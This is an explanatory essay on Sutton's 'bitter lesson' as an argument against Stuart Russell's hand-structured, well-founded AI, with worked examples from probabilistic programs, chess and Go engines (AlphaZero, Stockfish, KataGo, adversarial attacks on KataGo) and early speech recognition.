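# The bitter lesson as an objection to hand-structured AI

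## Sutton's claim and the AI designs it is used against

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the history of artificial intelligence (AI), general methods that exploit growing amounts of computation have in the long run beaten methods that rely on researchers' built-in knowledge of the task. Rich Sutton made this claim in a short essay in March 2019. He is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from reward by trial and error.

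Sutton's claim has since become an argument about the future of AI. Today's leading systems are built with deep learning, in which training adjusts billions of numbers inside a large neural network until its outputs are good. Nobody can simply read off from those numbers what the network knows or why it acts as it does. Some researchers would prefer to assemble AI from parts that people understand. One of the most prominent is Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook. Critics cite Sutton's lesson in reply, arguing that designs of this kind have been outperformed before and that a safe system much less capable than its rivals will not be used.

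### What Sutton claimed

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, rests the claim on four observations about the past:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers enjoy doing it.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite direction, by scaling up computation through search and learning.

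Sutton gives about a paragraph of evidence each for chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The cases share an economic explanation. The cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed. On that assumption, adding human knowledge is almost the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. If the cost halves every two years, a budget that buys one unit today will buy 32 in ten years, while a researcher's insight into chess provides its benefit only once.

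Sutton names two families of methods, search and learning, that seem to keep improving however much computation they get. Search means trying out many possible courses of action and comparing where they lead. Learning means adjusting the system in light of data or experience. Both turn extra computation into better performance without extra work from people, so Sutton advises researchers to build in only the methods by which a system can discover things, and to leave out what people have already discovered. The essay's examples of what to leave out are simple ways of thinking about space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries, all of which Sutton regards as part of an endlessly complex outside world.

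The essay also concedes that built-in knowledge helps at first, and that using it and using more computation "need not run counter to each other". Sutton gives practical reasons why they tend to: time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton further conceded that one can always start with human knowledge and add the scalable methods afterwards. Sutton said that nothing makes this bad in principle but that in practice it has always turned out badly, and admitted to speculating about why. Sutton also called the lesson an empirical observation about 70 years of history, which need not hold for the next 70.

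So the lesson is an induction from a few fields with a plausible mechanism behind it. Much of its support comes from the mechanism, because four cases would be a thin basis for a forecast if nothing explained why they came out the same way.

### A weak reading and a strong one

People cite Sutton for two different claims. The weaker one is that methods relying on built-in knowledge have tended to lose to general methods once enough computation was available. The stronger one is that making a general network bigger and giving it more data is all that is needed.

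Gwern Branwen stated the strong reading unusually clearly in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written in response to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model 117 times the size of its predecessor. Branwen's strong hypothesis is that once researchers have a network architecture that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks and so much data. A network learning to predict text picks up letter frequencies first, then spelling, then which words go together. The remaining errors are harder to remove, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer, and the network can remove them only by capturing something about causes and common sense. Until GPT-3 came out, Branwen had found this argument logically impeccable but wholly unconvincing.

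Sutton's statement that in the long run only the leveraging of computation matters does lean towards the strong reading. The rest of the essay does not go that far, since somebody still has to invent the search and learning methods that use the computation. Walton (2025), in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, grants that larger models and more training data have brought dramatic improvements, but argues that careful network design lets a smaller model do more with less data and computation. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) adds that, in practice, scaling works, but only if it is engineered very carefully and many pitfalls are avoided. That would explain why the field took so long to discover that scaling works, even though anyone could have tried a slightly bigger model.

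The weak reading is enough to support the objection to structured AI. Scaling takes ingenuity, but that doesn't help Russell if the ingenuity goes into training general networks rather than describing the world by hand. But the weak reading describes only a tendency, which can make it likely, but not certain, that structured AI will fail.

### Russell's well-founded AI

Russell calls the alternative well-founded AI. In AI2050's *Community Perspective* (2023), an interview for a research fellowship programme, he says the term means that people can rigorously understand how the system works, what knowledge and objectives it has, and what it will do. His lecture slides *Safe AI* (2023) list the requirements. The system is built on a formal language whose expressions have exact meanings and can be broken down into meaningful parts. Its designers derive the properties of the whole system from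 the properties of its parts and how they fit together. The underlying software is verified, which means there is a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires.

The design rests on the hypothesis that a general-purpose AI must know things and be able to reason with what it knows. The project summary, AI2050's *Stuart Russell*, illustrates this with LIGO, the observatory that detects gravitational waves with laser interferometers. A system would have to know physics to invent such an instrument, and it could not have learned that physics by looking at billions of earlier gravitational-wave observatories, because there were none. This is a good example of why a system needs knowledge, but it leaves open how the system gets it. Sutton's lesson counts against having a person write the physics in, but not against having the system learn it from textbooks and experiments.

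Russell's proposed formal language combines logic and probability because, as Russell (2014) puts it in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, "the world is uncertain and it has things in it". Logic that can describe objects and their relations is extremely compact. It can state the rules of chess in about one page, while a logic limited to separate true-or-false facts takes about 100,000. Russell thinks compact descriptions are also easier to learn, so the choice of language partly answers the worry that people would have to write everything themselves. Probability handles the uncertainty, and probabilistic programs are the practical tool for combining it with logic.

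### A burglar alarm as a probabilistic program

A generative model describes how data arise. A probabilistic program is a generative model in the form of a computer program that makes random choices. Russell's standard example, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, concerns a house alarm that a burglary or an earthquake can set off. In plain words the program reads:

```
burglary    happens with probability 0.003
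earthquake  happens with probability 0.002
alarm       sounds with probability
              0.9    if there is a burglary and an earthquake
              0.8    if there is only a burglary
              0.4    if there is only an earthquake
              0.01   if there is neither
```

Run forwards, the program produces one possible world each time: it draws a burglary or none, an earthquake or none, and then an alarm or silence. A million runs would give, on average, these counts:

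| What happens | Runs | Runs in which the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 6 | 5 |
| Burglary only | 2,994 | 2,395 |
| Earthquake only | 1,994 | 798 |
| Neither | 995,006 | 9,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 13,148 |

Now suppose the alarm is sounding and the owner wants to know whether there is a burglar. This is inference, working back from what one observes to its probable causes. Only the 13,148 runs with an alarm matter, and about 2,400 of them contain a burglary, so the probability is about 18%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without any runs:

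P(burglary | alarm) = P(alarm | burglary) × P(burglary) / P(alarm) = 0.8002 × 0.003 / 0.01315 ≈ 0.18

The vertical bar means "given". The figure 0.8002 is the probability of an alarm during a burglary, averaged over whether an earthquake also happens. The alarm raises the probability of a burglary about sixtyfold, from 0.3%, but three in four alarms happen with neither a burglary nor an earthquake, because quiet times are so much more common than burglaries.

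Then the radio reports an earthquake. That leaves 803 runs, of which about 5 contain a burglary, and the probability of a burglary drops to 0.7%. The drop follows from the model, without anyone writing a rule that news of an earthquake should reassure the owner about burglars. If the owner buys a better alarm that goes off for no reason a tenth as often, changing 0.01 to 0.001 in one line raises the original answer from 18% to 57%.

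This example shows the attraction of well-founded AI. Every number has a meaning that people can check against police or earthquake records, and they can trace any conclusion back to the assumptions that produced it. But people also supplied everything in the program. If the neighbour's cat keeps setting off the alarm, the program can only count those alarms among the unexplained 1% until somebody adds cats as a possible cause.

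Real problems need larger programs, and often the objects involved aren't known in advance. Russell's slides include a program for catching fake accounts. It draws a number of people, makes most of them honest, and gives each honest person one login and each dishonest person perhaps a hundred. Logins with the same dishonest owner trade with and recommend one another unusually often. The program can be run backwards from a record of transactions and recommendations to infer which logins share an owner, even though the data doesn't include the owners.

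The computation needed for inference grows quickly with the size of the model. With up to three earthquake regions and up to four houses in each, the alarm model already has 317,680,374 possible worlds. For larger models the usual tool is Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk among possible worlds that spends more time in the more probable ones. It is itself a general method, and its answers improve with more computation. The 2015 version of Russell's article, *Unifying Logic and Probability*, acknowledges that generic inference of this kind was still too slow, and that most real applications needed a specially designed sampling scheme. It adds that little was known about how to make learning a model's structure from data computationally feasible. Most applications therefore needed human work both to write the model and to make inference fast enough.

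### Where human knowledge enters a system

Deep learning uses some human knowledge, and Russell's programs do not consist entirely of it. *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) surveys ways of adding prior knowledge to machine learning and sorts them by where the knowledge goes in: the training data, the set of possible solutions the learner can consider, the learning algorithm, or a check on the finished model. The dispute over the bitter lesson calls for a slightly different division, because the "set of possible solutions" includes both the general layout of a network and an explicit account of the domain, which Sutton treats very differently.

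The first place is the architecture. Many vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. This assumption is an inductive bias, a preference for some explanations over others before the learner has seen any data. It usually helps with photographs but, as Walton points out, not with a QR code, where you can infer little about one pixel from the next. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems have kept, and does not criticize it.

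The second is a model of the domain, such as the alarm program, in which people state what exists and what causes what. Sutton mainly criticizes this kind of model.

The third is training data. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so Sutton told Patel that such models are both a way of using massive computation and a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of the bitter lesson. Few people who quote the lesson against Russell are making this argument about language models.

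Finally, designers can add knowledge through the objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes doing this through the loss function, the formula that scores a learner's errors. For instance, designers might penalise a network whenever its predictions break a known physical law. Even objectives that look neutral can take a lot of expertise to design. In *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021), Levine accepts Sutton's lesson but notes that, when learning without human labels, people often need considerable insight into the domain to design an objective that teaches a network anything useful.

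Every successful system therefore contains some human knowledge. The lesson depends on whether the supply of that knowledge can keep up with computation. The internet provided enormous amounts of text at little cost to the people training on it, but hand-written models of the world can grow only as fast as experts write them.

### The objection in three premises

With these distinctions in place, the argument against structured AI runs as follows:

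1. The historical pattern holds: as computation grows, general methods overtake methods with built-in knowledge, and they will go on doing so.
2. Structured AI of Russell's kind is on the losing side of that pattern.
3. An alternative that lags in capability will not displace deep learning.

Therefore well-founded AI will not displace deep learning, however safe it may be.

Evidence against the first premise would be a task on which a structured model has stayed ahead even though general methods had ample opportunity to catch up. A current lead is not enough, because Sutton's claim is about the long run and sets no date, so a defender can always reply that general methods will catch up later. It is more useful to look for the crossover, the amount of data or computation at which the general method overtakes the structured one. If the crossover on some task requires more data than will ever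 be available, cheaper computation alone will not let the general method reach it. The premise would also be in doubt if general methods stopped improving with scale, which Russell believes has already happened.

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus objected that Sutton had picked tasks with fixed bounds, such as playing a game or labelling a picture, and that common sense has no such bounds. That was a fair point in February 2020. Three months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which could translate, do arithmetic and solve analogies after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no training specific to any of these tasks. The pattern Sutton described now appears to extend to open-ended language.

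The second premise is less secure than it first appears. Sutton's list of things not to build in, which includes objects and multiple agents, closely resembles what a probabilistic program might contain, and some people who build structured systems accept the premise. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a language system made of grammar rules, logical statements and a graph of probabilities, and places it "squarely on the side Sutton warns against". But the paper argues that earlier systems of this sort failed because of annotation, and that their logical representations were sound. Projects that recorded the meaning of sentences in formal terms, it says, depended on people who were slow, expensive and inconsistent. If that is right, a machine that did the annotating would remove the obstacle and leave the structure in place.

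A probabilistic programming language is distinct from the models people write in it, and the language itself contains very little knowledge of any domain. If search and learning produced the models, the system would be using the methods Sutton recommends, and the second premise would be false for it. Nor does Sutton's argument count against a system merely because it is restricted to one field. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that, as scaling proceeds, people need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system still gains from working on nothing else. The premise can be tested by giving a structured system ten times the computation and no additional human work. It is wrong about that system if performance keeps improving, and right if performance stalls until an expert adds more code.

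The third premise concerns the people who build, buy and regulate AI, so a technical result could not settle it. Russell accepts that his approach should be judged on capability. He told AI2050 that he aimed to show it is "both powerful and safe" and so draw effort away from deep learning. It would count against the premise if customers or regulators knowingly chose a weaker system because they could understand it. It is also unclear whether an alternative has to match general models at all. Russell also sketches a route that does not depend on anyone's preferences, in which computer hardware runs only software that carries a proof of safety. Under that rule, a well-founded system could displace a more capable network that had no such proof.

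## Chess and Go

Chess and Go give the clearest support for the objection's first premise, that general methods overtake methods with built-in knowledge as computation grows. The strength of programs in these games is also unusually easy to measure, because two programs can play each other thousands of times. However, every leading program has used both computation and knowledge, so the record is not a simple contest between the two.

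### Deep Blue's speed and its chess knowledge

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs of this kind combine a search, which tries out sequences of moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which scores the position at the end of each sequence. Sutton reads Deep Blue as a victory for massive search. The machine had 480 special-purpose chips and examined an average of 200 million positions per second.

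Deep Blue's designers put chess knowledge first. "Chip speed is secondary", according to slides on the chip from the Hot Chips conference. The designers aimed to build in every evaluation term found in chess books, add terms for every known weakness of computer players, and leave room for external hardware to fix new weaknesses as they appeared. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) also calls speed secondary, though still important. The team could have made the chips much faster but judged this too risky in the time left before the match.

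Deep Blue is weak evidence that computation beats built-in knowledge, because it had a great deal of both and the match doesn't show how much each contributed. However, Hsu observes that a newer manufacturing process and a redesign could take a single chip from about 2 million positions per second to about 30 million, perhaps enough to beat the world champion from a desktop computer. This supports Sutton, because the improvement would require no new knowledge of chess.

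Leading chess programs kept the same basic design for another twenty years. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version of Stockfish that won the 2016 computer championship. It evaluated positions by adding up hand-written terms for material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and much else, with weights set by hand and by automatic tuning. It also had a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endgames with up to six or seven pieces.

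Researchers had been trying to replace the hand-written evaluation with a learned one since at least 1995, when NeuroChess won 13% of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. In 2015, a program called Giraffe reached the level of an international master, which is very good for a person but well short of the best programs. Chess would have looked like an exception to the bitter lesson at that time.

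### How self-play turns computation into knowledge

The change came from Go, in which players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures the opponent's stones by surrounding them and wins by controlling more of the board. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in 2016, and beat Ke Jie, another of the best, in 2017.

AlphaGo started from human knowledge, which it got from its training data. The Deccan Herald's *Recognising artifice artificial intelligence* recounts that DeepMind trained its networks on millions of moves by human players, then improved them by having AlphaGo play against itself. Russell (2023), in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, calls AlphaGo a traditional game-playing system that explores a tree of possible moves, with deep networks for choosing branches and evaluating positions. The tree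 search was an old idea, and people supplied the rules of Go, but the two learned components handled tasks for which earlier designers had needed expert players.

DeepMind then removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by self-play, though it still exploited the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value. AlphaZero dropped that as well, and used one method with nearly identical settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The method is a loop:

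1. A network with random initial settings takes in a position. It outputs a probability for each move and a value between −1 and 1, its estimate of the result.
2. A search runs 800 simulations from that position. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good values so far, and that it has seldom tried.
3. The program picks a move in proportion to how often the search visited it.
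4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's visit counts and its values towards the actual results. The loop then starts again with the better network.

The second step is where the program can correct the network's mistakes. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that KataGo, a later program of the same type, uses to choose which move to explore next. It picks the move with the highest

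average value so far + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

where P is the network's probability for the move. Suppose the search has made 100 visits. A move that the network rates at 60% and that already has 80 visits gets a bonus of only 0.08. An untried move rated at 10% gets a bonus of 1.1, so the search will look at it. If it turns out well, its average value rises and it attracts more visits.

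Training then turns the search's discovery into a habit of the network. The quantity that AlphaZero's training minimises is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large network settings

Here v is the predicted value, z the actual result, p the network's probability for each move and π that move's share of the search visits. The sum runs over all moves. In a position with three moves, for example, the network might give them probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%. After 800 simulations the moves have 200, 480 and 120 visits, or 25%, 60% and 15%. The middle term starts at 1.69 and falls to its minimum of 0.94 when the network's probabilities match those shares. The next time the position arises, the network will favour the second move immediately, and the search can use its 800 simulations to explore what follows that move. The first term ties training to actual results, because the winner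 of each game depends on the rules and not on the network's predictions.

Silver and colleagues report these results from matches of 100 games:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 90 | 60 |
| Draws | 72 | 2 | 0 |
| Losses | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Hours of training | 9 | 12 | 34 |
| Self-play games | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |

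In chess, AlphaZero became stronger than Stockfish after four hours of training. But DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, and one chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. The match between the two programs wasn't a clean comparison of methods, because AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors.

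During the match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish 70 million. Deep Blue had examined 200 million, so the best chess programs became stronger while examining fewer positions per second. Much of the computation had moved into training and into a far more compute-intensive assessment of each position, so "more computation" in Sutton's sense doesn't have to mean more brute-force search.

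AlphaZero still had some knowledge built in. It had the exact rules, a grid-shaped input that matched the board, a maximum game length for chess and shogi, and the typical number of legal moves, which determined how much it explored. Its convolutional network suits Go well because the rules are the same everywhere on the board and captures depend on neighbouring points. It suits chess less well because a queen can cross the board in one move and pawns only move forwards. The method still worked for chess, which suggests that its success did not depend on the network happening to suit the game.

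DeepMind used a general method to train a separate, specialized network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### Stockfish deletes its hand-written evaluation

AlphaZero replaced every part of the old design at once, so its win over Stockfish doesn't show which part was limiting chess programs. Stockfish's own history is more informative, because its developers replaced the evaluation and kept the search.

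In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that takes basic inputs such as the positions of the pieces. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network is fast enough for ordinary processors because a typical move changes only a few pieces, so the program has to recalculate only part of it. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543 against the version without it, a gain of 93 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points means scoring about 64%. A second test with longer games and more processing power showed a gain of 89 points.

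The developers trained the network on millions of positions evaluated by moderately deep searches. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to produce immediately an evaluation that had previously required a search. Until then, Stockfish's only evaluation function had been written by hand, so the experts' work presumably helped train the networks that replaced it.

According to *Stockfish NNUE*, a patch later that month kept the old evaluation for positions where one side was far ahead in material, because speed mattered more than accuracy there. This hybrid gained another 20 points. It is a small example of the combination that Sutton regards as possible in principle but bad in practice.

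Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation alongside the neural network for three years. The developers had hoped that the hand-written code would suggest further inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* records that this "did not materialize". In August 2023 they deleted it, which removed about a quarter of the program's code. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the program was around 2 Elo points weaker without it. By then the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki, as quoted in Lichess' *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*. A player 250 points weaker than an opponent scores about 19%. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, added a second, smaller network to evaluate lopsided positions, which had been the hand-written code's last remaining use.

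This is close to a controlled test of Sutton's claim. Volunteers had refined the old evaluation for years and tested changes to it in many games, so it didn't lose because of neglect. But the result applies only to judging positions, because Stockfish continued to use alpha-beta search, an algorithm from the early decades of AI that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

### What knowledge of Go is worth

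David Wu created KataGo by starting from AlphaZero's method and putting some knowledge of Go back in. The program still began with random play and was trained on no human games. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on about 27 graphics processors (GPUs), or 1.4 GPU-years. ELF had taken about 74 GPU-years, roughly 50 times as much.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days or so of training with one component missing each time. The last column shows how many times longer the full version would have needed to train without that component.

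| Component removed | Specific to Go? | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | No | 1.37 |
| Forcing the search to try neglected moves, then correcting the training data for this | No | 1.25 |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | Yes | 1.65 |
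| Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts | Yes | 1.55 |

The Go-specific inputs give the network information that a player would otherwise have to work out, such as how many empty points adjoin a group of stones, or whether an opponent can capture the group through a forced chase called a ladder. The ownership target instead adds detail to the result of each game. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, but if the network also has to predict who will own each point, its errors show where the misjudgement was. Wu thinks this would also help in other domains where an outcome is made up of smaller outcomes that a network can predict separately.

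Multiplying the factors gives a speedup of about 3.6 from the general techniques and 2.6 from the Go-specific ones. Together they explain about a factor of 9 in the 50-fold speedup. Wu suspects that this understates their effect, since several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remainder to differences in engineering.

The 2.6-fold saving let one programmer with a modest number of GPUs compete with Facebook. But if computation halves in price every two years, cheaper hardware provides the same saving in less than three. This is a small example of the bitter lesson, though people who need a strong program now are right to build in what they know. KataGo's features also did not stop it from improving later. By 2022, after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training, it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and it still used Go-specific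 inputs. Perhaps these did no harm because the network could learn to ignore them, whereas Stockfish's old evaluation had fixed the score of a position directly.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

The best evidence against taking these victories at face value also comes from KataGo. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave, Russell and colleagues trained a network solely to beat it. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself, and learned only from its own turns.

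The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hand-written rule blocked this by allowing KataGo to pass only when its remaining moves could no longer affect the outcome. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often puts its chance of winning above 99% until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary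 took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the paper, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus describes Pelrine as a strong amateur and reports a score of 14 to 1 in one series. Other players have used the strategy against several other leading programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

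KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the trick was under way. This stopped the original adversary. After further training, Wang and colleagues' adversary was winning 47% of games again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More training on such positions.** A new adversary won 56% of games against KataGo's network of May 2024, even at 65,536 visits per move. Another beat the network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits, with a trick that did not involve rings at all.
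- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The final version of KataGo usually beat every adversary it had met in training. A newly trained one beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much computation as the defence had used.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which makes weaker assumptions about neighbouring points. It reached professional strength and fell for the same trick.

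The third result suggests that the inductive bias of convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program whose only opponent has the same blind spot will seldom lose because of it. No later work appears to have produced a Go network that withstands newly trained adversaries.

In 2016, after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol, Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* that deep learning's core techniques were "surprisingly powerful". But in 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that the Go results suggest deep learning's apparently superhuman performance "may sometimes be illusory", because the systems may fail in situations unlike their training data.

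Russell seems to be right about rings of stones. Amateurs easily learn that a surrounded group is in danger whatever its shape, and KataGo had learned something narrower that nearly always gave the same answer. A person could learn this without hundreds of thousands of practice positions. But "illusory" is too strong for the rest of KataGo's play, which remains far better than any human's against opponents who don't use such tricks. Game-playing networks are also not always as shallow as this example may suggest. AI2050 lists a 2024 paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, among the results of Russell's own project.

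This evidence does little to answer the objection to structured AI. Neither study tested a Go program built from concepts that people understand, so neither shows that such a program would be harder to exploit, let alone that it would play as well. The closest thing to a test is the hand-written rule about passing, which completely stopped the first adversary, whereas extra training only made the ring trick harder to find. That favours structure, but the rule fixed only one mistake that people had already seen, and the next adversary found another.

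### Rules, simulation and score

Board games suit general methods for reasons that many other tasks don't share. The rules are short and completely known, so a program can simulate as many games as its hardware allows, without waiting for events in the world or risking any damage. Every game also ends with an indisputable result. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in a December 2018 interview, quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the way one state leads to the next is so well specified.

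AlphaZero relied on all of this. Its 44 million games of chess took only computation to generate, and each came with a correct label. It also had an exact model of its world that people wrote and can check, which Russell wants a well-founded system to have. This model, the rules of chess, was so small that writing it took almost no effort, and the difficulty lay in working out its consequences. Nobody can write down such a model for a conversation or a street scene. Without one, a structured system has no easy starting point, and a general method can't generate its own experience and has to learn from data people have collected.

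## Speech and text

Speech and text have no short rulebook like that of chess, so every method has had to get its knowledge from experts or from recordings and documents that people produced. Speech recognition is also the closest historical parallel to Russell's proposal. From the mid-1980s until about 2010, the best speech recognisers were probabilistic models whose parts people understood. These models had outperformed expert-written rules before neural networks overtook them.

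### The 1976 speech contest

Sutton cites a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In his account, methods built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to newer statistical methods that did much more computation.

The results don't bear this out. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, list the goals that the programme's planners set in 1971. Within five years, a system should understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It should handle 1,000 words and an artificial grammar, and misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences. Four systems took part in the final comparison in 1976:

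| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Average number of words that could come next | Sentences misinterpreted | Computation (million instructions per second of speech) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 22 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Only Harpy clearly met the goals. HWIM and SDC's system were tested on harder languages, with far more words possible at each point, so their error rates are weak evidence about their methods. But Harpy and Hearsay-II, both from Carnegie Mellon University, handled the same spoken queries about a collection of documents, and Erman and colleagues consider the two systems' results directly comparable.

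Hearsay-II consisted of separate programs, each handling one aspect of speech, such as syllables, words or grammar. They posted guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other programs could extend or revise them. The program that proposed words from sounds found only about 75% of the words actually spoken, and on average it ranked a correct word fourth or fifth among about 20 wrong ones. Following up every guess would have taken too long, so the system had to drop many early, sometimes including the right one.

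Harpy's designer, Bruce Lowerre, had its knowledge combined in advance. People wrote a grammar, a diagram of each word's possible pronunciations, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. A compiler then took 13 hours to merge these into a single network of 15,000 nodes. Each path through the network was one way of saying a sentence the grammar allowed. To recognise a sentence, Harpy worked through the recording from start to finish, keeping only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far. It typically checked only about 3% of the nodes.

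Harpy, the winner, contained a great deal of human knowledge. It also used the least computation of the four systems during recognition, partly because the 13 hours of compilation had done some of the work in advance, much as AlphaZero moved computation from play into training. Erman and colleagues think that Harpy beat Hearsay-II because it could search more of the possibilities, had better rules for word boundaries, and had been tuned much more. Sutton could cite the wider search as support, but the rules for word boundaries favour built-in knowledge.

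The programme did produce a statistical system, Dragon, which James Baker built at Carnegie Mellon using a hidden Markov model. Frederick Jelinek, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009), calls Dragon clearly the best of the programme's recognisers, ahead of Harpy. He was not a neutral judge, since he led IBM's speech group, which took the same approach and later hired Baker, and Dragon does not appear in the final comparison. But Dragon did influence the winner, Harpy, which came out of a study of Dragon and an older system, Hearsay-I, according to the abstract of Lowerre's thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Harpy represented knowledge as a network of states, as Dragon did, but left out Dragon's probabilities for moving between them. Because the 1976 winner had dropped some of the statistics, Sutton's account fits the following decade much better.

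### How a hidden Markov model recognises a word

IBM's speech group started work in 1972. As Jelinek tells it, the company worried that customers would eventually stop needing faster computers, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use up a lot of computing power. The group treated recognition as a problem of inference:

Ŵ = the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W)

Here A is the recorded sound and W a possible sequence of words. P(W), the language model, is the probability that someone would say those words. P(A | W), the acoustic model, is the probability that saying them would produce this sound. By Bayes' rule, the sequence with the highest product of these two probabilities is the most probable one given the sound.

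The acoustic model is a hidden Markov model. It treats a word as a chain of hidden states, which correspond roughly to the successive parts of its speech sounds. About a hundred times a second, the current state produces a sound, and the model then either stays in that state or moves on. The probability of a sequence of states s together with a sequence of sounds o is the product of all these steps:

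P(s, o) = a(start, s₁) b(s₁, o₁) × a(s₁, s₂) b(s₂, o₂) × … × a(last state, end)

where a is the probability of going from one state to the next, and b is the probability that a state produces a particular sound. A toy model of the word "no" might have one state for each speech sound and distinguish only two kinds of sound, a hum and a vowel:

```
state n   hum 0.8, vowel 0.2    then stay 0.6 or move to o 0.4
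state o   hum 0.1, vowel 0.9    then stay 0.7 or end the word 0.3
```

Suppose the recording is hum, hum, vowel. The word has to start in n and end from o, which leaves two possible histories:

- n, n, o: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0415
- n, o, o: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0060

Together these give P(A | "no") = 0.0475. The first history accounts for 87% of this, so the speaker probably moved from n to o after the second hum. The word "know" sounds the same and also gives 0.0475, so the choice between them depends on the language model, which will assign "know" a much higher probability after "I don't".

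A long recording has too many possible histories to check one by one. But each state depends only on the one before it, so the Viterbi algorithm can find the most probable history with work that grows only in proportion to the number of states and the length of the recording. Inference is therefore much easier than in Russell's models of unknown objects.

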